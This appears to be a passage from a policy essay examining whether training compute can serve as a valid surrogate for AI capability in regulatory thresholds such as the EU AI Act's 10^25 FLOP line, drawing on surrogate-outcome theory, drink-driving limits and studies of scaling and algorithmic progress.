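Medical researchers have good reasons to want a substitute, called a surrogate, that they can measure instead of deaths. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, note that trials with direct outcomes, such as survival, take substantial resources, which gives researchers a strong incentive to look for designs with fewer patients and shorter follow-up. Regulators like compute for similar reasons, because they can get the figure early and with few resources.

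In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out when such a substitute is valid. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. A surrogate is valid if a test for an effect of Z on S is also a valid test for an effect of Z on T. The main conditions for this, apart from the treatment having an effect on the surrogate, are

Pr(T | S) ≠ Pr(T)

Pr(T | S, Z) = Pr(T | S)

The inequality means the surrogate carries information about the outcome. The equation means that once we know the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient had tells us nothing more about the outcome. In other words, a surrogate has to predict the clinical outcome and capture all of the treatment's effects on it (DeMets, *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*).

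Suppose, using invented figures, that 4 per cent of patients with few extra beats die within a year, and 10 per cent of those with many. With a drug, 80 per cent of patients have few extra beats, compared with 20 per cent without it. If the equation holds, deaths should be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10, or 5.2 per cent, with the drug and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10, or 8.8 per cent, without it. In the actual trial, patients on the drugs died more than twice as often as the others, so the treatment must have affected survival in a way that the surrogate, the number of extra beats, did not capture.

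Before the trial, doctors had good evidence for the inequality but almost none for the equation. People who propose a new rule are usually in the same position, because nobody can observe the effects of a treatment or regulation that does not exist yet. Even a surrogate that predicts deaths perfectly in the treated and untreated groups separately can mislead if the treatment changes the risk that goes with each value of the surrogate.

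The equation also requires a surrogate to capture every effect of a treatment, and few do. A regulator would do better to ask how large the uncaptured effects are and whether they outweigh the benefit, as they did in the heart trial.

### Why alcohol limits work

The legal limit on alcohol in a driver's blood rests on a looser relation between alcohol and crashes than many people suppose. Most American states set the limit at 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres of blood, and many European countries at 0.05. In Virginia Beach, researchers for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration compared more than 3,000 drivers who had crashed with about 6,000 who had not, stopped at the same places and times of day as the crashes. Drivers at 0.05 were about twice as likely to crash as drivers who had drunk nothing, and drivers at 0.08 about four times as likely.

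In Mitchell's terms this relation is weak. If a sober driver had one chance in 100,000 of crashing on a trip (an invented figure), a driver at 0.08 would have four, and 99,996 of 100,000 such trips would end without a crash. The risk also varies between people, and tends to rise faster with alcohol in young drivers. The curve has no special point at 0.05 or 0.08. Countries choose different limits because they weigh the errors differently, as we would expect from the cut-off formula.

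The raw correlation can even be the opposite of the real effect. In a study in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in the early 1960s, drivers with a very small amount of alcohol in their blood crashed slightly less often than drivers with none. Later analysts traced this to differences in drinking habits. Frequent drinkers were more common among the drivers with a little alcohol, and they crashed less often than occasional drinkers with the same amount in their blood. Among people with similar habits, the risk rose with alcohol. A government that based policy on the raw figures might have encouraged drivers to have one drink.

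The case for the limit rests on more than roadside correlations. In experiments, volunteers given measured doses of alcohol reacted and steered worse. A 2001 review for the US *Guide to Community Preventive Services* also found that when states lowered their limit to 0.08, deaths in alcohol-related crashes fell by a median of about 7 per cent.

Drivers respond to the blood alcohol limit, as Lucas would expect, but most of the ways they can respond make them safer. They can drink less, wait longer before driving or take a taxi. It is hard to have less alcohol in the blood and be just as drunk. But someone who replaces alcohol with another drug may pass the breath test and be no safer, so most countries have separate rules for drugs.

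The law probably changes the correlation that researchers measure at the roadside. If cautious people stop driving after drinking, those who continue may be more reckless than drinking drivers used to be, and the measured risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 could rise. The correlation would then not be exactly invariant, but the change would be harmless because the limit would still pick out dangerous drivers and lowering blood alcohol would still reduce the danger.

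### What each standard would have decided

The invariance standard, which requires something like a law of nature, would have ruled out alcohol limits for drivers. These limits save lives, even though the relation between alcohol and crashes is only probabilistic and differs between drivers.

A regulator using a standard of past reliability would have made the opposite mistake and accepted the heart drugs. Extra heartbeats had predicted sudden death, and the drugs suppressed them. The regulator could have stated a clear domain (heart attack survivors with at least six extra beats per hour) and a short period, and the evidence would have looked sufficient.

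The bounded-reliability standard avoids this mistake only if the stated domain includes conditions after the rule takes effect. The rule-maker therefore needs to add a sixth statement to the five, explaining how the people covered are likely to respond and why the relation would still hold. A rule-maker could say of alcohol that drivers can hardly lower the reading without becoming safer, but nobody could have given such an explanation for the heart drugs before the trial.

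### Compute under a rule

Regardless of the law, AI developers have commercial reasons to make their models more capable and to spend less on compute. Because compute is expensive, nobody buys a very large amount of it without expecting a better model, which helps to keep compute and capability correlated. But the expense also leads every developer to look for ways to get more capability from each operation, which gradually weakens the correlation. The shift of compute to later stages of training, which surprised Erben and colleagues, made commercial sense even without a threshold.

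A threshold adds a third pressure, because a firm that wants to avoid the duties may change its training to keep the counted compute below the limit while losing less capability than the regulator expects. The usual reply, made by Heim and Koessler, is that with a given method, using less compute produces a less capable model. If so, a compute limit works like a blood alcohol limit, and a firm that stays below it ends up with the kind of model the rule was meant to leave alone.

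The strength of this reply depends on how far above the threshold the developer planned to be. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million. If the legal duties cost $2 million (an invented figure), a developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would save $1.4 million in compute and $2 million in duties by stopping just below 10^25. The rule would more than double the savings from a smaller run. The drop in capability would be hardly noticeable, since the model's loss would be only about 0.006 higher on the invented scaling curve used earlier.

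A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP is unlikely to shrink it to avoid the duties. Stopping below 10^25 would save about $63 million in compute, and avoiding the duties would add only about $2 million, or 3 per cent, to that saving. The developer had already decided that the extra capability was worth more than $63 million. Stopping would also increase the loss by about 0.065, more than ten times as much as in the other case.

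So the reply is strong for the leading developers but weak for those near the threshold. This is tolerable in a screening rule, since a model planned at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is barely more capable than one at 10^25. A regulator can also allow for the weakness by setting the threshold a little lower.

The reply also assumes that the developer's method stays the same and that the compute being counted is what produces the capability. Both assumptions are reasonable for a training run that a firm has already planned. They are less reasonable over several years, because firms can direct their research towards whatever the rule leaves out. How hard they try depends on what the rule costs them:

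| Rule | Use of compute | Developers' reason to respond | What has to remain true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify a regulator | Screening | Slight | Models above the threshold are still the ones most worth examining |
| Carry out costly tests and precautions | Mostly screening | Moderate, and concentrated near the threshold | The same, and few highly capable models sit just below it |
| Train with no more than a fixed amount | Control | Very large for every leading developer | Less compute still means a less capable model after developers have adapted |

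A notification duty adds only a tiny incentive to reduce compute compared with the commercial one. At the same prices, a method that halves the compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP is worth about $35 million, and developers will look for it whether or not they have to notify. In Lucas's notation, the change in λ hardly changes θ.

A cap is much more disruptive than a screening rule, under which a firm that wants a more capable model can still buy more compute and accept the duties. Under a cap, the whole commercial reward for capability goes to methods that improve models without using more training compute. Suppose that a government caps training at 10^25 FLOP when the leading models use 10^26, and that better methods had been cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year. Developers could match the old leading models within the cap in about 2.1 years. If the cap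 led them to put more effort into such methods, and the yearly factor rose to 4, they would need only about 1.7 years.

A cap would still leave models weaker than they would otherwise have been, because without it the same developers would have had both the better methods and more compute. The relation between compute and capability is causal, unlike the relation between rings and births, so restricting compute restricts capability at any given moment. But the figures from before the cap would overstate how long the effect lasts, and a government that relied on them would repeat the mistake that Lucas found in the estimates of the tax credit.

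### Looking for the rule's own effects

A regulator cannot randomly apply a threshold to some developers and not others, as the heart researchers did with their drugs. It can still check the equation in Prentice's criteria, with Z as the rule, S as compute and T as capability. The equation requires models with the same compute to be as capable under the rule as they would have been without it. If developers are getting around the rule, models just below the threshold should be unusually capable for their compute, compared both with earlier models (after allowing for improvements in methods) and with current models far from the threshold.

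The number of models on each side of the threshold is another clue. Tax economists look for groups of taxpayers who report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. Suppose the general distribution of training runs leads a regulator to expect about six models between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and about six between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25. If it finds eleven below the threshold and one above it, the threshold is probably affecting developers' plans. The position of a cluster can also help show which law developers are responding to, since it should appear below 10^25 for EU law and below 10^26 for American state laws.

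These checks need compute figures for models below the threshold, and they cannot always separate the rule's effect from ordinary cost-saving. For example, Anthropic has stated that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. A company might stay under that figure because of the law, but the price of compute is reason enough, and Anthropic has argued for a lower threshold, which would cover more of its models. The motive makes little difference to screening, since the rule misses a capable model below the threshold either way, but it matters when the regulator decides what to do next. If developers are responding to the threshold, they will adjust to a new one too, whereas if they are only becoming more efficient, a lower threshold will catch the models that the old one missed.

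## How stable the compute–capability relation has been

A regulator trying to tell evasion from ordinary efficiency gains needs to know how compute and capability were related before anyone had a legal reason to use less compute. Most published studies describe models from that period, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. In their 2025 summary of the evidence, Erben and colleagues report that pre-training compute correlates strongly with prediction error and weakly with performance averaged over many tasks, but does not reliably predict performance on a single task.

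### Compute and prediction error

Much of the evidence for the strong correlation comes from 231 language models that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared in 2024. Models from larger training runs clearly had lower error. The data end in 2023, but newer experiments show which parts of the pattern still hold.

Studies keep finding a power law between compute and excess loss, but its exponent depends on the setup. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and found a scaling exponent of 0.093. Another group had found 0.092 to 0.106 with slightly different data and the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. A well-known 2022 study, which used a different tokenizer and different data, found 0.154. Ten times the compute removes about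 19 per cent of the excess loss if the exponent is 0.093, and about 30 per cent if it is 0.154.

*Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) examines when researchers can carry a scaling law from one kind of data to another. The law stays the same if the change to the data is reversible, and shifts predictably if the change loses information. The researchers used laws fitted to general text to predict how language models trained on electronic health records would scale. In a separate test with increasingly noisy measurements over time, their predicted exponents for how quickly error falls with more data were within 3 per cent of the true values. This is invariance in Woodward's sense, with a stated range, though it concerns only prediction error.

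### Single tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often prediction error is a good guide to a model's score. They counted a task as predictable if the scores closely followed a simple curve such as

y = a · exp(c · x) + b

where y is the score, x is the model's prediction error, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the task. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent, passed. On the others, scores fell as models improved at prediction, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve or showed no trend.

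For a regulator, a falling score is a more serious failure than a sudden jump, because it contradicts the claim that models with lower error do better. A sudden jump makes a score hard to forecast, but the model with lower error still does better. The share of tasks on which larger models do better is therefore probably higher than 39 per cent.

The results also depend on how researchers run the test. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, one study found no trend because its models, which had at most a billion parameters, were too similar in prediction error. Models near a legal threshold are far larger, so some of the irregularities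 may disappear at that scale.

The review *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a more encouraging result. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that prediction error corresponds to capability as long as the pre-training data stay the same, even if the model's size, architecture or tokenizer changes. The data are thus the background condition that matters most for this link. Rival companies use different data, so a regulator comparing their models cannot assume that the one with lower prediction error is more capable.

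Developers can also improve a single skill with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent. Specialised training on synthetic data raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 68 per cent with only about 2 per cent more compute. Small models still seem to lack the flexibility of large ones across subjects. Averaged scores are therefore a fairer test of a threshold meant for general-purpose models, although developers may be able to improve a dangerous skill with little extra compute too.

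### Averaged scores

The largest recent analysis is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log C + period + developer + remainder

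where y is a model's score as a fraction and C is its training compute. The period term captures methods that the whole industry adopted, the developer term captures a company's own advantages, and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to the model. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which lets the researchers fit a straight line even though scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69.

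Compute accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45 per cent among those from ten major developers. In Mitchell's terms, the relation is real but not very strong. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. A model trained with 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP could therefore match another from the same company trained with 10^25. On a test of difficult mathematics, the efficiency gap was 186-fold.

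Mertens and colleagues report a much closer connection between compute and capability for the leading models. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of the fitted performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the earliest period, and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5, the best model of the latest. They conclude that scale drives progress at the frontier more than secret methods do. This would support a threshold aimed at the most advanced models, but the percentages describe only one model in each period and depend heavily on an uncertain compute figure.

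Mertens and colleagues say that compute rose by a factor of nearly 5,000 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so a 5,000-fold rise would put GPT-4.5 at 4.2 × 10^27. OpenAI has not published the true number, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute of notable models, estimates 6.4 × 10^25, about 65 times less. On that estimate, compute rose only 76-fold, and its contribution to the gain in log-odds falls from about 2.9 to 1.5. The finding that compute matters at the frontier would probably still hold after a correction, but the figure of 80 to 90 per cent might not.

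In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. They estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model scores 50 per cent when the two are equal, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Because they built the scale without compute data, researchers can use it to test whether compute predicts capability.

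Within a family of models trained in the same way, they expected a straight line:

R = m · ln C + b

In the equation relating capability R to training compute C, the slope m measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures how good the training method is. There was enough data to estimate m for three model families, all from Meta and with four models each. The slope was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. At the average of 0.168, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At the lowest slope, it adds only 0.28. So even the benefit of extra compute changed between generations of one company's models, and twelve models are a small basis for applying the average to the whole industry.

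### How fast the compute needed falls

For a threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability, the crucial figure is g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that this compute halves every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Most newer estimates of g are higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, excluding distilled ones, so g is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. Plausible values of g range from 1 to 50, depending on which Meta model family is used to estimate the slope. The period term in Mertens and colleagues' equation implies a 7.5-fold gain between the earliest and latest periods, or about 3.4-fold a year between their midpoints. This estimate includes only gains from methods that spread across the industry.

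In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10× a year, counting improvements in all stages of training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value lies between 2× and 50×. The highest estimate here is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with record-low compute. The median result is 16× a year, and a weighted average is 60×.

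Entering these values into the usable-period formula, T = ln k / ln g, shows how much depends on them. Here k is the tolerated drift:

| Estimate | g | Usable period if k = 3 | Usable period if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared methods only | 3.4 | 0.9 years | 1.9 years |
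| Ho, Denain and colleagues, leading models | 6 | 0.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 0.5 years | 1.0 year |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 0.4 years | 0.8 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 0.3 years | 0.6 years |

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. In the three years since, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about 9-fold on Gundlach and colleagues' estimate and 1,000-fold on Epoch AI's. If the threshold is meant to track a fixed level of capability and a 10-fold drift is tolerable, it would be out of date on every estimate except the lowest. If a regulator also needed six months to notice a problem and a year to amend the rule, only the three lowest estimates would leave enough time to correct the threshold.

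The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figures measure how little compute a developer needs to reproduce an ability that some model already has, which makes them more relevant to a fixed-level aim. Developers who are catching up can use better data, distillation and published methods. The lower figures of Ho, Denain and colleagues measure how efficiently the leading developers reach new levels.

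*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, notes that three sources agree on a g of about 3 to 4. They are the Ho and Besiroglu estimate, an informal guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracks the falling price of running models and removes the part due to cheaper hardware. That price could fall without any change in the compute needed for training, so the third figure does not belong in the formula, and the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

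The high estimates also have problems. A line through a handful of record-holders is very sensitive to each of them. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, over a year. Picking the models with the lowest compute also tends to pick those whose compute has been underestimated. However, MIRI's figures leave out many companies' private models because there are no good compute estimates for them, and the author suggested in the post's discussion that this probably makes the measured rate too low.

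The older estimate is also uncertain, because Ho and his co-authors assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. A cautious regulator with a fixed-level aim would still plan for a g of at least 6, because the lower estimates either end in 2023 or leave out improvements that developers use.

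### Gains that depend on scale

The formula treats g as the same for all models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most single changes, such as a better way of adjusting the parameters, saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate effects.

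The switch from LSTMs to transformers had a different effect. Many language models before 2017 were LSTMs, networks that process text one token after another. Transformers needed about an eighth of the compute that LSTMs did to reach a fairly high prediction error, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. The advantage grows with scale because the two designs have different exponents.

A short derivation shows why. Suppose that the excess loss is A₁ · C^(−a₁) with an old method and A₂ · C^(−a₂) with a new one, where a₂ is larger. If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with an amount C′ that satisfies

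A₂ · C′^(−a₂) = A₁ · C^(−a₁)

Solving for C′ gives a saving of

C / C′ = (A₁ / A₂)^(1/a₂) · C^(1 − a₁/a₂)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the saving is the same at every scale. If a₁/a₂ is 0.8 (an invented figure), the saving rises in proportion to C^0.2, so a method that saves a factor of 10 at 10^23 FLOP saves a factor of 25 at 10^25.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to the compute of typical notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and obtained a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of this gain came from the move to transformers and a better division of compute between parameters and data. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. The extrapolation is very long, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters. They also did not test improvements in data.

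If they are right, much of the apparent progress came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scales. A cap on training compute would make developers look harder for efficient methods, but the methods they already had would stop becoming more valuable because training runs would stop growing. Nobody has measured which of these opposing effects is larger.

Epoch AI's article argues that scale is probably not the whole explanation. In the year before February 2026, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do. A compute cap would do little to stop developers from improving their data.

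Gundlach and colleagues also show that g depends on the baseline. They consider a series of ever larger transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models grows about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A regulator should therefore measure progress against the methods that developers were using when legislators set the threshold.

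### Reasoning training

The relation could also fail if developers start building a different kind of model. Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind examined this possibility in a joint 2025 article. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Developers have since added reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering.

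The article compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on difficult mathematics problems. The reasoning training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The article estimates that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Part of the gain came from letting o1 compute for longer when answering, rather than from the reasoning training.

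Epoch AI estimates in a later article that early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth as much compute as models without reasoning training to perform equally well on such tests. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and a tenth as much for reasoning training. The total of 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP is below the EU threshold, but on these tests the model would perform like one with 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training alone.

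Combining Ho, Denain and colleagues' capability scores with Epoch AI's compute estimates shows how far this has disturbed the ranking:

| Model | Capability score | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 2.65 | Less than GPT-4.5 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning setting | 2.47 | Probably below 10^25 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 2.29 | Probably below 10^25 |
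| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 2.26 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 2.22 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Among the three models without reasoning training, all from OpenAI, more compute goes with greater capability. The pattern does not hold across the whole table. Two small reasoning models that were probably below the EU threshold score higher than Claude Opus 4, which may have used more than 15 times as much compute. They reached the same capability by a second route that needed much less compute, which is the kind of counterexample Beatty's strong contingency would lead us to expect.

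Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. At the average slope of 0.168, GPT-5's lead of 0.56 over GPT-4.5 is equivalent to using about 28 times the compute. The slopes of the separate Meta families give between 16 and 106 times. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, so the reversal may have been temporary. Developers who find an inexpensive new way to improve models use it first and then return to larger training runs.

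In 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Even at tenfold every five months, reasoning training that began at a tenth of the size of pre-training would catch up in about seven months. In February 2026 there was still too little public data to establish a reliable trend. The growth weakens Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pre-training, because that count might leave out a large part of the compute that makes a model capable. The EU's cumulative total includes reasoning training, but counts every operation equally, regardless of how much it adds to capability.

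### Computation at the time of use

A model's score also depends on how much computing it does while answering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports tests of leading models on seven difficult benchmarks with different computing budgets. Scores rose with the budget on all seven. Raising the budget above what researchers typically use improved scores substantially on advanced mathematics, a broad set of expert questions and cyberattack tasks, but much less on health questions and two tests of software engineering.

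A statement that a certain amount of training compute produces a certain capability is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the compute budget for running the model. A regulator that tests a model on cyberattack tasks with a small budget may conclude that the model is harmless when a determined attacker could get much more out of it. A relative aim depends on how models rank, and larger budgets do not necessarily change the ranking. They would if some models gained much more from the extra compute than others, as Tillman's comparison of two kinds of reasoning model suggests they can.

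Tools also improve a model's performance without adding to its training compute. The joint article from 2025 reports that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them. Companies now sell models inside products that can run code and search the web, and they keep improving these products after training ends.

### Distillation

DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with only 3 per cent of BERT's training compute. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, equivalent to almost 28 million hours on one H100 processor. If distilling GPT-4o reduced compute by the same proportion, the copy would need about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU threshold. The proportion may not carry over from BERT, which is a much smaller and older kind of model, but even a reduction several times smaller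 would still be large.

This is a serious failure for a fixed-level aim, because the copy may have almost all the dangerous abilities of the original model. It is less serious for a relative aim. Epoch AI's 2026 article points out that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but does not by itself take a developer beyond the best model available to learn from, and somebody still has to train that model, usually with a lot of compute. The distinction is not perfect, since the article's author thinks that o3, a leading model of its time, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

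Distillation may also explain some of the differences between companies. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek. Microsoft's Phi models learned largely from synthetic data. GPT-4o, a stronger model, produced much of the data for phi-4, and producing the data took compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Some of what looks like greater skill at training therefore probably comes from another company's compute.

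### Testing the relative aim

A threshold with a relative aim works only if the models above it are few and are the most capable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimated that about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and 2 exceeded 10^26 in April 2025. It forecast 103 to 306 models above the lower figure and 45 to 148 above the higher one by the end of 2028. A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 ranged from 10 to 80.

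Nobody can yet say which forecast was closer. Epoch AI's own list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and names another 22 that might be. Only Grok-3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26. But as of November 2026 the list contained no model released after mid-2025, so it provides almost no evidence about the period the forecasts cover.

The indirect evidence is mixed. The projection from May 2025 assumed that the number of notable models with known compute would grow by 18 per cent a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. But Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold in the following months.

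The count from mid-2025 shows that the 10^25 threshold covered too many models. If 33 models were above it, at most 61 per cent of them could be among the twenty most capable. If the 22 uncertain models were above it too, at most 36 per cent could be. The proposed threshold of 10^26 would have covered only two models at that time, but Erben and colleagues wanted 10 to 20.

A threshold tied to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steadier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts that 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. With Grok-3 as the largest run, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six models on Epoch AI's list have estimates above that, and another eight have no estimate.

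A compute threshold that covers a manageable number of models may still miss the right ones. One of the six models above the threshold is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in 2023 and has long since surpassed. OpenAI's o4-mini would be far below the threshold, although its capability score is within 0.2 of GPT-5's.

How models rank in capability also depends on the task. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capability index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. With gaps this small, it would be hard to say which model is more advanced even if their developers had published their compute figures.

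Bertuzzi describes the dispute over the EU threshold as an early test of whether the AI Act can keep up with the market, and of how adaptable rules can be without becoming unpredictable for companies. Ansari (2026) objects in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the Act allows the threshold to be updated but gives no formula for doing so. An automatic formula based on the largest training run would answer this objection, but the evidence from reasoning models suggests that the Commission would still need to designate some models individually.

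### Undisclosed training compute

All these results depend on compute figures that companies mostly keep secret. Epoch AI rates its estimates as high-precision for only 9 of the 33 models on its list, low-precision for 14 and speculative for 10, and it gives no number for 8 of the speculative ones. Stanford HAI reports that the most capable systems are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and the size of their training data.

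When a company publishes too little about a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's benchmark scores, as it did for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a model is likely to be above a compute threshold. But the method assumes that compute and benchmark scores are related, so researchers who use these estimates to test that relation will find it partly because it was assumed. For example, GPT-4o falls in order between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 partly because its compute was estimated from its scores.

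Epoch AI checked the method on models with known compute and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimates would put two models in the wrong order about 5 per cent of the time when one used ten times as much compute as the other. With a twofold difference, they would do so about 31 per cent of the time. Public data can therefore show a trend across a thousandfold range of compute, but they are unreliable for ranking models close to a threshold.

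The Commission should have better information about models above 10^25 FLOP, because their providers must notify it. But Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on companies' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.
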